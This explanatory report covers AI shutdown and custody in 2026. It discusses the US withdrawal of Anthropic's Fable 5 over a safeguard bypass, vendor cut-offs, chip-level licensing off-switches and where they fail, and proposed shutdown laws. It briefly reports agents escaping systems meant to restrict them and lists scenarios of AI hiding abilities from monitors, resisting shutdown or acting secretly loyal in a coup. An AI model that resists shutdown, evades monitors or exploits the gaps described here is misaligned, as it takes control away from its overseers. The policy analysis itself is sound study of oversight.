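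The Commerce Department had not previously treated remote access to software as an export. A Fable user sends a prompt and receives an answer, but never sees the weights or the code. The government could argue that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak, because the rules on sharing technology with foreigners inside the country exempt ordinary programs in machine-readable form, even though engineers can, with much effort, work out the original code from them. One customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), House members called the order a significant new use of export controls.

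The government justified the order by citing the risk that someone could get past Fable's safeguards and use its hacking abilities. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision came from the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". He also confirmed that the order had not gone through a multi-department review, which he said the law did not require for this kind of letter.

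Some officials also blamed Anthropic's attitude, telling Axios that the company had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. They claim in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that Anthropic failed to "honor" the president's 2 June executive order on AI and cybersecurity. The executive order only set up a voluntary process for sharing models with the government before release, and Perez points out that it expressly declined to authorise mandatory approval.

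In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and harmless, and essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws. It said it knew of no technique that unlocked the model's dangerous abilities in general, and it doubted that any vendor could prevent every narrow bypass. Anthropic argued that if the government recalled models on this standard, developers could hardly release any new ones. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted Congress to establish a fair and transparent process based on technical facts.

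Anthropic later repeated the Amazon researchers' work on other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. The researchers had also got Fable to write code that exploited one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could do this too, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, withdrawing Fable deprived attackers of very little they couldn't get elsewhere, and an order to Anthropic had no effect on a developer in China.

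Those tests are Anthropic's own. Anthropic showed the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, who told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. The government has not published an assessment to compare with theirs, so it may have had evidence that Anthropic and Moussouris did not see. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks the White House needs the power to take such a model offline when it has a good reason, that it had none here, and that Anthropic should still have taken Fable down when officials asked.

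### How access returned

Access came back in three steps. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use the model, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models. Fable returned to users worldwide on 1 July, about eighteen days after they lost it.

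Before then, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks more of customers' harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to help with testing, a share of its computing power and quick warnings about serious bypasses.

The effects reached other vendors. On the day of the partial exemption, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. It complied under protest, according to Perez. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew his agency had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process. A person familiar with the matter told Axios the result was a "de-facto licensing regime". Once vendors expect such an order, a government may be able to get what it wants without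 issuing one.

### Commercial and political cut-offs

Vendors also cut off customers for reasons of their own. Cursor, a coding harness, lets users choose among models from several vendors. SpaceX bought the company behind it for $60 billion in August 2026. On 28 August, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November and would give it no new models before then.

In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI says it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms, because other companies owned by Elon Musk had broken theirs. OpenAI's contract let it cancel within a limited time after a change of ownership, and it gave the maximum notice of 76 days. OpenAI also had a commercial interest. The analyst firm IDC argues in *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) that the decision would strengthen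 Codex, OpenAI's rival to Cursor.

Cursor could have managed without OpenAI. Its co-founder Michael Truell said that OpenAI's models handled about 5% of its user traffic (The Indian Express, *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models*, 2026). Developers could also have kept using those models through Cursor by paying OpenAI directly, although *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (Popular AI, 2026) warned that several of Cursor's most convenient features would not work that way. A company that sent all its requests to OpenAI would have been in a far weaker position.

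OpenAI extended access when the deadline came instead of cutting it off. On 2 December it announced a new agreement that kept its models in Cursor, by then renamed Grok Build, and added more capable ones. *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) mentions stronger protections on how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs, but neither company disclosed the financial terms.

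A dispute over an email account has become a standard example of a political cut-off. In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. The Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email and had moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, replied in June that the company had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. Microsoft had also said it was in contact with the court throughout the process that led to Khan's "disconnection". These statements are compatible because the court was the customer and Khan was one of its users. They do not establish whether Microsoft or the court closed his account.

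Bove reports that the US Department of Defense, an Anthropic customer, designated the company a "supply-chain risk" after Anthropic refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a narrower refusal in a statement on 26 February 2026. He objected to mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and offered to help the military move to another provider if it wanted to leave.

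The department's lawyers worried that Anthropic might disable or alter its model during a military operation. Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's work for governments, denied in a March court filing that the company could do this once the model was running in the military's systems. If he is right, a vendor can give up the power to stop one customer's copy without releasing its weights publicly, though it can still refuse to supply the next version.

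| Case | Who acted | Reason given | Warning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | The US Commerce Department, through Anthropic | National security | Hours | All users lost access; Fable returned after about 18 days |
| Cursor, 2026 | OpenAI | Distrust of the new owner | 76 days | The companies reached a new agreement |
| Court prosecutor's email, 2025 | Disputed, after US sanctions | The sanctions | Unclear | The prosecutor lost his account; the court kept its service |
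| Defense Department, 2026 | The department, as a customer | Anthropic's limits on military use | Days | Anthropic challenged the designation in court |

A vendor that cuts off a customer for commercial reasons tends to give the notice its contract requires, and the customer can use that time to move to another vendor. But a government can demand that a vendor act the same day, and can make the same demand of the other vendors the customer might move to.

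### The case for leaving the switch with vendors

Central custody lets a developer stop a dangerous model, which is why OpenAI could shut down its research models after the attack on Hugging Face. It also makes faults easier to repair. When Anthropic brought Fable back with a new classifier, the classifier applied to every user from the first day, and nobody could keep using the version without it. A developer that finds a flaw in a published model can only offer a corrected version and hope that people switch, and anyone who wants to exploit the flaw has a reason to keep the old one.

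Central shutdown works only if the vendor is willing to act. Stopping a popular model costs its vendor money and may help its competitors. Anthropic believed that Fable was safe and resisted requests to withdraw it. With central custody, a government needs to send an order to only one company. This is a great advantage if the government is right about the danger, but if it is wrong, everyone who uses the model loses it at once.

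### The power this gives to its holders

People who depend on a model have little say in how its vendor runs it. The vendor can raise its price, refuse certain kinds of work or give a favoured customer better access. Competition limits this as long as several vendors offer similar models and customers can switch between them.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe the extreme case in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). In the past, anyone who seized a country needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and technicians, who could refuse. If AI systems could do their work, a small group might no longer need them. The group could build AI systems that obey only its leaders, make systems that other people use secretly loyal to those leaders, or keep the most powerful AI capabilities to itself.

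People plotting a coup would need to keep a model running for themselves while denying it to their opponents, which is much easier when one organisation holds all the copies. An off-switch that stops the model for everyone would not be enough, because the plotters would lose it too. A superficially similar arrangement existed for a few days in June, when the government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 while most other people could use neither model. The purpose was to protect critical infrastructure, and nobody seized anything, but the episode shows that a state and a vendor can readily arrange selective access.

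The coup scenario assumes AI systems that can replace soldiers and officials on a large scale, a capability well beyond anything in the incidents of 2026. It also doesn't mean that developers should publish their most capable models, since that would arm plotters along with everyone else. Davidson and colleagues recommend giving several independent bodies access to the same capabilities, checking models for hidden loyalties and setting rules for how companies and governments may use them. All of this is possible while a few organisations hold the weights, provided that none of them can change the rules alone.

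### Exit

Advocates of local custody want people to be able to leave their vendors. Blockchain Commons, an organisation that promotes personal control over digital identity and computing, responded to the Fable withdrawal by urging people to own their models, hardware and keys. It argues that an ability that depends on someone else's approval is only a permission. It quotes Ahmad Osman, who advocates running models at home: "Claude is Anthropic's agent, rented to you." It admits that the immediate disruption was minor, since Fable was only days old and Anthropic's other models still worked.

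Customers who can leave a vendor may benefit even if they stay, because the vendor has more reason to treat them well. John Dickerson, the chief executive of Mozilla.ai, recommends that companies be able to fall back on an open-weight model or one on their own premises, even if they normally use a vendor's. His company makes tools for this, but the advice is sound for anyone who could not tolerate suddenly losing access to a vendor's model.

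Whether a fallback is worth its price depends on how likely a withdrawal is. Suppose a company loses $100,000 for each day without its agent, and expects a 10% chance each year of an 18-day outage, as long as Fable's. Its expected loss is 0.1 × 18 × $100,000, or $180,000 a year. A weaker model that could do 70% of the work would save $126,000 a year, so it would be worth keeping ready if that cost less than $126,000 a year. If the chance of an outage were 1%, the model would save only $12,600 a year.

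The fallback also has to be beyond the reach of whoever caused the withdrawal. A second American vendor would protect a European company against a quarrel with the first, but the US government could order both to stop. A model downloaded to the company's own machines would protect it against both vendors and the US government. But the model would also keep running if it turned out to be dangerous and the company refused to stop it.

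Most people who want the best models can't leave the vendors entirely. Dickerson acknowledges that running a large model takes expertise, energy, chips and space in a data centre, even when its weights are free. A household can own a small model outright. A city or a group of hospitals might afford a large one, and some governments want to provide one for the whole country.

### How far national custody removes dependence

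National AI programmes are meant to give a country models and computing power that no foreign company can withdraw. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's known AI supercomputers and China about 15%, so most countries start with very little.

A foreign vendor or its government may be able to stop AI agents running in a country's own data centres. In Abu Dhabi, the Emirati company G42 is building a centre called Stargate UAE, which the American companies OpenAI and Oracle plan to operate with Nvidia chips. The Emirati authorities could cut the centre's power, but they might not be able to keep OpenAI's models running there if the US government ordered OpenAI to stop.

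Switzerland went further with the Apertus model. Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre trained it on a public supercomputer in Switzerland, and in September 2025 they published its weights, training data and methods. No foreign vendor can withdraw it. The larger version has 70 billion parameters, so its weights take up 35 GB at 4 bits per weight and fit on two high-end gaming graphics cards. But it is weaker than the leading commercial models, and the supercomputer it was trained on uses Nvidia chips.

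How much a foreign component matters depends on whether agents that are already running need its supplier's continued help.

| What remains foreign | What the other government could order | Effect on agents already running |
|---|---|---|
| A model served from abroad | The vendor stops answering requests | They stop within hours unless they have a fallback |
| The company operating a local data centre | The operator suspends accounts or withdraws its staff | They may stop within hours, even though the machines are in the country |
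| Cloud software on national machines | The supplier ends licences, support and updates | They stop at once if the software checks its licence online; otherwise they become less secure |
| A downloaded base model | The developer supplies no later versions | They keep running on a model that gradually falls behind |
| Chips already in place | The manufacturer sells no replacements | They keep running until too many chips fail, unless the chips contain a remote off-switch |

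National custody of the weights and machines therefore protects well against a sudden cut-off, even if the chips are foreign, but much less well against a long embargo. If a fifth of a country's chips failed each year and it could not replace them, about half would remain after three years. The country would have time to negotiate or find another supplier, which the users of Fable 5 did not have.

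Countries disagree about whether a national model may build on a foreign one. South Korea's government runs a competition to develop domestic models, and in January 2026 it eliminated the technology company Naver, which had used weights from Alibaba's Qwen in one component. Disqualifying a model for using foreign weights is stricter than continuity of service requires, because Alibaba cannot withdraw weights that Naver has already downloaded. The rule makes more sense as a precaution against hidden faults and as a way to ensure that Korean engineers could train a replacement if Alibaba stopped publishing its models.

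National custody also gives the country's own government the power to shut agents down. For a hospital, this is probably an improvement, since the government has strong reasons to keep the hospital running. A newspaper that investigates that government might be safer with a foreign vendor, or with a smaller model on a computer in its own office.

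## Could an off-switch be built into chips and data centres?

Today's chips keep working even if their owner is in a dispute with the supplier, but some researchers want chips that need regular permission to run. Whoever controlled that permission could withhold it to stop every model on those chips, including a stolen or published one. No published work reports that anyone has built such a chip. Products available in late 2026 can locate AI chips or disconnect an agent from its model, and a data centre's operator can cut the power.

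### How a licensed chip would work

In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes scattering thousands of small circuits called security blocks across each chip. Each block does a simple but essential job, such as sending data left or right, and works only while it has an allowance.

1. When the chip powers on, every block's allowance is zero. Each block generates a random number.
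2. The chip's owner sends these numbers to an authoriser, who signs each one with a private key. The signed reply is a licence.
3. The block checks the signature against a public key wired into its circuit. If the signature is valid, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
4. Every operation the block authorises reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops doing its job, and the chip no longer computes correctly.

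Petrie leaves open who the authoriser should be, but mentions national regulators and countries that have signed an agreement. An old licence can't be reused because it matches an old random number. The public key can check signatures but not create them, so a thief who takes the chip apart won't find a key that can sign licences.

The chip can stop without anyone sending it a command. Petrie chose this design because an "off" signal can't reliably reach a chip whose location is unknown and whose owner has shielded it and disconnected it from the internet.

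To bypass the switch, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) considers 40,000 transistors per block a tight budget once designers add defences against attackers who measure a block's power use or disturb its voltage. Nobody has yet manufactured the design or tested it against physical attacks.

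### How long should a licence last?

A chip with a 30-day licence can run for up to 30 days after the authoriser decides not to renew it. An hourly licence stops the chip much sooner, but the chip can't distinguish a refusal from a network fault, so any fault may also stop it. The table assumes that a chip in constant use renews its licence only when the old one runs out, and that a fault can begin at any moment.

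| Length of licence | Longest run after a refusal | Average run after a refusal | Chance that a six-hour network fault stops the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 30 minutes | 100% |
| 1 day | 1 day | 12 hours | 25% |
| 1 week | 7 days | 3.5 days | 3.6% |
| 30 days | 30 days | 15 days | 0.8% |

If a chip renews an hourly licence only when it expires, a ten-minute fault has a one in six chance of stopping it. Owners can reduce this risk by renewing early. A chip that renews a one-day licence every hour always has at least 23 hours left, but it can then also run for at least 23 hours after a refusal. Better cryptography can't remove this trade-off, because the chip keeps running for the same time whether a fault or a refusal prevents renewal. The authoriser also has to ration licences, because each one adds to the allowance and an owner could otherwise store up months of use.

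Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriers carrying storage devices as backup ways to deliver them. The allowance counts operations, so a 30-day licence lasts 30 days at full use and 60 days at half speed. It resets to zero whenever the chip loses power, so a data centre needs new licences to restart after a power cut, even if the old ones had weeks left. An authority that could cut the power and refuse new licences could stop the chips at once and keep them off.

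Expiring licences take effect too slowly to stop an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but they suit slower problems, such as smuggled chips, a forbidden training run or an escaped agent running long-term on somebody's servers.

### Locating chips, disabling them and cutting the power

Ansari rates 20 hardware controls on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Location checks are among those closer to deployment. A server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the signal goes there and back within four milliseconds, the chip must be within 600 kilometres. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem nearer without copying its secret key. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

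Knowing a chip's location does not stop it from running, but one proposal would disable any chip whose location the authorities cannot verify. Another would cut a chip to 1% of its speed when its licence expired. Ansari thinks remote disabling still needs research, and rates it as politically speculative because few countries would accept a foreign off-switch in their machines.

A data centre's operator can cut the power today. If an outsider disconnects the site from the grid, its batteries and generators may keep it running. Ansari gives no rating for power cuts, but considers power monitoring ready for finding large sites. Power readings alone can't show whether a site is training AI or running a climate simulation, so they can't identify which site to disconnect.

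| Measure | Effect on a running agent | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting a data centre's power | Stops it, along with everything else there | Exists |
| Location software | None | Available to owners who install it |
| Tamper-resistant location checks | None, unless a failed check disables the chip | Proposal |
| Licences enforced by existing security hardware | Slows or stops it when the licence expires | Proposal; some components exist |
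| Petrie's security blocks | Stop it when the allowance runs out | Proposal |
| Licences that several states must sign | Stop it if too few states sign | Speculative proposal |

Ansari found no prototype of Petrie's chip or of a system for joint control by several states. The closest existing technology is the security hardware in Nvidia's H100, which can already prove which firmware the chip is running. But Nvidia designed it to protect cloud customers from one another, and it does not protect the chip from an owner who attacks it physically.

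Nvidia's Sentry, launched in September 2026, stops the agent and leaves the chip running. Nvidia's *Inside NVIDIA Sentry* (2026) describes software on a separate processor, the BlueField-4, which sits on the agent's only path to its model. The software inspects the traffic, examines the memory the agent is using, and can contain the agent within milliseconds, according to Nvidia. Because the agent runs on a different processor, it should be unable to alter the software. This addresses a weakness exposed by the July incident, when agents gained control of systems meant to restrict them. But Sentry protects only data centres that install it, and an agent with a second route to a model would escape it.

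### Which chips would an off-switch miss?

Manufacturers can't add security blocks to chips they have already sold. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. Petrie cites a finding that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If that continued and every new chip had an off-switch, chips without one would provide half of the total after ten months and about 4% after four years. But those older chips would still have all the computing power they had at the start, minus whatever had worn out, and that would be enough to run the models of that earlier time.

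Petrie's main aim, preventing the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, does not cover the gaming cards on which people run models at home. To control those models, the authoriser would have to license millions of computers, and a fault in the licensing system could turn them all off.

A country that designs and makes its own chips can also leave the off-switch out. Ansari warns that the leverage to require such controls depends on a few companies making nearly all advanced chips, which may not last. More efficient models also need fewer chips. An off-switch in the chip would therefore work best against large fleets of agents and very large training runs, and would do little about a small model on a laptop.

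### An off-switch shared between states

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) proposed a "symmetric international off-switch", with which countries including the United States, Britain and China could quickly deactivate AI systems worldwide. The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, has developed the idea further. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the team distinguishes building the ability to halt AI from deciding when to use it, and considers how far AI could spread before a halt became impractical. One of its suggested limits on AI development is the point at which a model is so capable that publishing its weights would leave the world unable to build an off-switch.

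In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would limit the size of training runs and ban dangerous research, but people could keep using today's safe applications. A hospital could keep using its agent, for example, even if the company training that agent's successor had to stop. They believe the treaty would work technically if countries adopted it now, but acknowledge that the political will does not exist.

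Each side would need to know where the other's chips are and what they are computing. Inspectors can already visit data centres and count chips. To check what the chips are computing without seeing a company's secrets, they would need tools such as tamper-resistant meters and proofs of how a model was trained. Ansari says these tools still need research and estimates that the most important ones are six to eight years away or more. Inspectors would also have to look for banned research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), also from MIRI, suggests that the ban might have to include work on decentralised training, because such training could make the chip controls useless.

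A government could open its own chips in a laboratory and alter them. Ansari thinks this is impractical for thousands of chips and that inspectors should aim to detect tampering, as in nuclear inspections. If a state had altered 1% of its chips, inspectors who examined 300 at random would have a 95% chance of picking at least one altered chip, though they would still have to recognise the alteration. A backdoor added at the factory is more dangerous because it could affect every chip in a production run.

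The states would also have to agree how many of them must sign each licence. Suppose five states each hold a key. If all five must sign, any state can halt the chips by refusing, and so can anyone who destroys one key. If one signature is enough, all five must refuse to cause a halt, and a thief needs only one key to keep the chips running. If three must sign, it takes three refusals to halt the chips and three stolen keys to keep them running. Ansari notes that nobody has worked out what should happen when a state fails to respond.

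### The dispute over kill switches in chips

In the summer of 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over possible "tracking and positioning" features in the H20, a chip it had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*). Nvidia denied that its chips had any such features. In August it published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which urged American policymakers not to require them.

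Nvidia called a built-in kill switch "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It cited the Clipper Chip of 1993, an American encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found serious flaws. That comparison is weaker against Petrie's design, which is public and has no secret key inside the chip. An attacker also can't send the chip an "off" command. But Nvidia's broader point about single points of failure still applies to the licensing service. Someone could steal its keys and run every chip without permission, or destroy them and disable every chip permanently. Petrie would keep backups in several places, require several parties to sign, and use different keys for different batches of chips. These precautions limit the damage, but the licensing service would still be a very attractive target.

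Whoever holds the keys could also abuse them. Nvidia compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. The withdrawal of Fable 5 shows how quickly a government can use such power through a vendor, and licensed chips would let the government stop downloaded models as well. Requiring several governments to sign the licences would prevent one from using the switch alone only if enough of the others were willing to keep signing. The country that controls chip production has little reason to share the keys unless it gets something in return, such as a rival's agreement to the same limits.

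Foreign buyers may stop buying the chips if they don't trust them, which would also reduce the number of chips the switch could control. China's questions about the H20 show that buyers can become suspicious even when the manufacturer denies that its chips have a switch. An open design that buyers could inspect might reassure some of them more than a denial they can't check, but it would not reassure a government that expects the switch to be used against it.

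### What the United States is about to require

Nvidia's 2025 statement favoured optional software under the user's control. But on 30 November 2026 it announced that neoclouds (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States must install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can show American auditors where the chips are. The software works with Nvidia's three latest generations of data-centre chips and covers more than 100,000 of them, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Jacobs explained in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the software could not disable a chip when Nvidia introduced it.

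The Chip Security Act would require some form of tracking for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The semiconductor industry's trade group, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirement "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a congressman co-sponsoring the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this.

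Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by early December congressional leaders had agreed to include the bill in the annual defence package. Congress has passed that package every year for half a century but had not yet passed this one. The version of the bill that a House committee approved in March gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and lets it choose between methods such as location signals and periodic inspections. Rehman (2026) argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that inspections should instead be random or at very short notice, because a smuggler who knows the date can move the evidence first.

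The bill is meant to reveal smuggled chips and would not require an off-switch. If a check showed that a chip was in the wrong country, the American authorities would still need somebody there to turn it off.

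## Who may lawfully order a shutdown, and on what evidence?

A government that could switch off chips would still need legal authority to do so, and few laws give anyone that authority over AI. Perez surveyed forty instruments for governing AI, including laws, treaties and company policies, from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping a system. None fully sets out how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve and when the system may run again.

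### Four questions for any stopping rule

Perez judges each instrument by four questions. What can people technically stop, how quickly and with what side effects? Who may stop it, and over whose objection? What evidence is enough to justify a stop? Whose knowledge counts when people start, confirm or contest a stop?

The last two questions are easy to confuse. A log that shows an agent copying passwords may be enough evidence to stop it, but if only the vendor can read the log, a regulator has to take the vendor's word for what it contains. Perez thinks the dispute over Fable 5 was mainly about who should have the final say on the model's safety. Nobody doubted that Anthropic could cut off access.

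People may not use a shutdown control even when they have the authority and the evidence to do so. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station in Massachusetts, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders walked past for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. Every rider had plain evidence of danger and permission to press a marked stop button. A law that empowers someone to stop an AI agent also has to give them a reason to use that power.

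### Europe, Korea and a vetoed Californian bill

The EU's AI Act goes further than any American law. Its stopping rules apply to high-risk systems, which include those used in hiring and emergency triage. Article 14(4)(e) requires that the people overseeing such a system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it safely. Article 26(5) requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to suspend use once it has "reason to consider" that the system presents a risk. A hospital whose triage agent starts ranking urgent patients last would have to stop using it without waiting for an official to order it.

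Perez objects that the Act does not settle who else may order a suspension, what evidence is needed or when use may resume. National authorities can make a company correct, withdraw or recall a dangerous system, but they must evaluate it first, which could take longer than the three-day attack on Hugging Face. Neither article applies yet, because an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

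Article 60 of Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization provides for an "emergency shutdown" of intelligent information services, but according to Perez this applies only when a government agency requests it.

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*). *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'* (Jackson, 2025) reports that companies including OpenAI, Meta, Google and Hugging Face criticised the bill, partly for "technically infeasible requirements". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The objection that shutdown is infeasible is strongest for models with published weights, but the bill's final text covered only models and derivatives that the developer still controlled.

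### The AI Kill Switch Act

Congress has not passed a law on stopping AI systems. The most detailed proposal is H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Representatives Ted Lieu (D-California) and Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas) introduced on 23 July 2026. The text Lieu's office published is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

The bill covers companies that operate an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, or a product that includes one. To be covered, a company must also offer that technology to others through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, counting its affiliates. The bill exempts companies that supply the technology only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. The Department of Homeland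 Security would update the definitions every year.

Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from answering requests, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The department would also consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one ability or moving a service to a backup.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these stops after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. First the Secretary would have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred, which means one of the following:

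- the system, or someone else, interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- the system hid an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- its unintended conduct killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in damage;
- it escaped control, for example by pursuing a goal its developer did not intend or by gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

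The Secretary therefore wouldn't have to wait for deaths to issue an order, but a credible warning wouldn't be enough, because something on the list must already have happened.

The company would have to obey as soon as practicable, preserve the weights and records, warn users and confirm that it had carried out the order. Officials would then check that it had complied. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. For a company just above the revenue threshold, 25 days at the maximum penalty would equal a year's revenue from the model. A company with $10 billion a year in revenue from its model takes in about $27 million a day, so it could defy the order and still take in more than it paid in penalties. The government could also ask a court to force it to stop.

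A company could petition the Secretary within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and a petition left unanswered would count as refused. The company could also ask a federal appeals court in Washington for review within 60 days of the order. The bill does not set a condition for lifting an order.

It is unclear whether the bill would have covered the July attack. The bill excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing" from covered incidents, and OpenAI's agents were taking a test. The government could argue that the test stopped being structured once the agents reached another company's systems, since the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. But most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, and the bill identifies covered companies by the technology they offer to others. On a narrow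 reading, an order might have reached only the few agents that ran on a commercial model. The department could try to close this gap when it updates the definitions, but closing it in the bill would be better.

### Emergency buttons and technical standards

The AI Emergency Button Act would leave the shutdown decision to companies. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, says it would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States and make the developer, not the government, responsible for using it. As of 15 September, Congress had no timetable for voting on this or two other AI bills, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*.

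The next day Kennedy asked the Senate to advance his bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it. *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026) reports that Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks, which Kennedy rejected as a further delay. H.R. 9917 addresses Paul's worry about breadth with cost and revenue thresholds that would exclude most medical software, though not a medical product built on a covered model if it earned enough to meet the revenue threshold.

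Representative Tom Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican, introduced a House bill with the same name on 24 September. The bipartisan Stop Rogue AI Act, introduced nine days earlier, would instead have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop standards and guidelines for controlling AI agents, according to ITPro. Josh Gottheimer, one of its sponsors, complained that nobody can see the agents loose in networks "or verify who built them". Standards could help with that, but they do not give anyone the power to order a shutdown.

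None of these federal bills had become law by early December 2026. Any that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

### California tries again

On 18 September 2026 Governor Newsom of California signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). It gave state officials two months to consult experts and recommend changes to the law, including a kill switch for the most advanced models that independent organisations would test continually, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). The order did not require companies to install anything. Newsom conceded that the term "kill switch" "means a lot of things, depending on who you talk to" (The Tribune's *California Governor issues Executive Order to hasten AI safeguards and “kill-switch” framework*).

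*AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* proposes that developers prepare a plan with their cloud providers for halting training, disabling agents and restricting access. Independent testers would check that a model could not resist the plan or copy parts of itself elsewhere. The state would step in only if the developer could not or would not act, according to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*.

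A state order would need strong evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of an AI model. It would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the immediate danger passed. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds that the state's emergency office would investigate after every order.

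These are recommendations, and California has no such power until its legislature grants it. Legislators can propose bills from 7 December, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Newsom's elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has said he will work with them to turn the recommendations into law.

| | Who is covered | Who decides on a stop | Trigger | Review | Restart |
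|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 26(5) | Organisations using high-risk systems | The organisation itself | Reason to consider the system a risk | No procedure in the article | No condition |
| H.R. 9917 | Companies selling access to very costly models | The Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident has occurred | Petition to the Secretary; appeals court | No condition |
| Senate emergency button bill, as Kennedy describes it | Sellers of advanced models in the US | The developer | The developer's judgement | No government order to contest | Presumably the developer's choice |
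| California's recommendations | Large developers | The developer first, then the state | Imminent catastrophe or serious risk of losing control | Court, while the order is in force | Once the immediate danger has passed |

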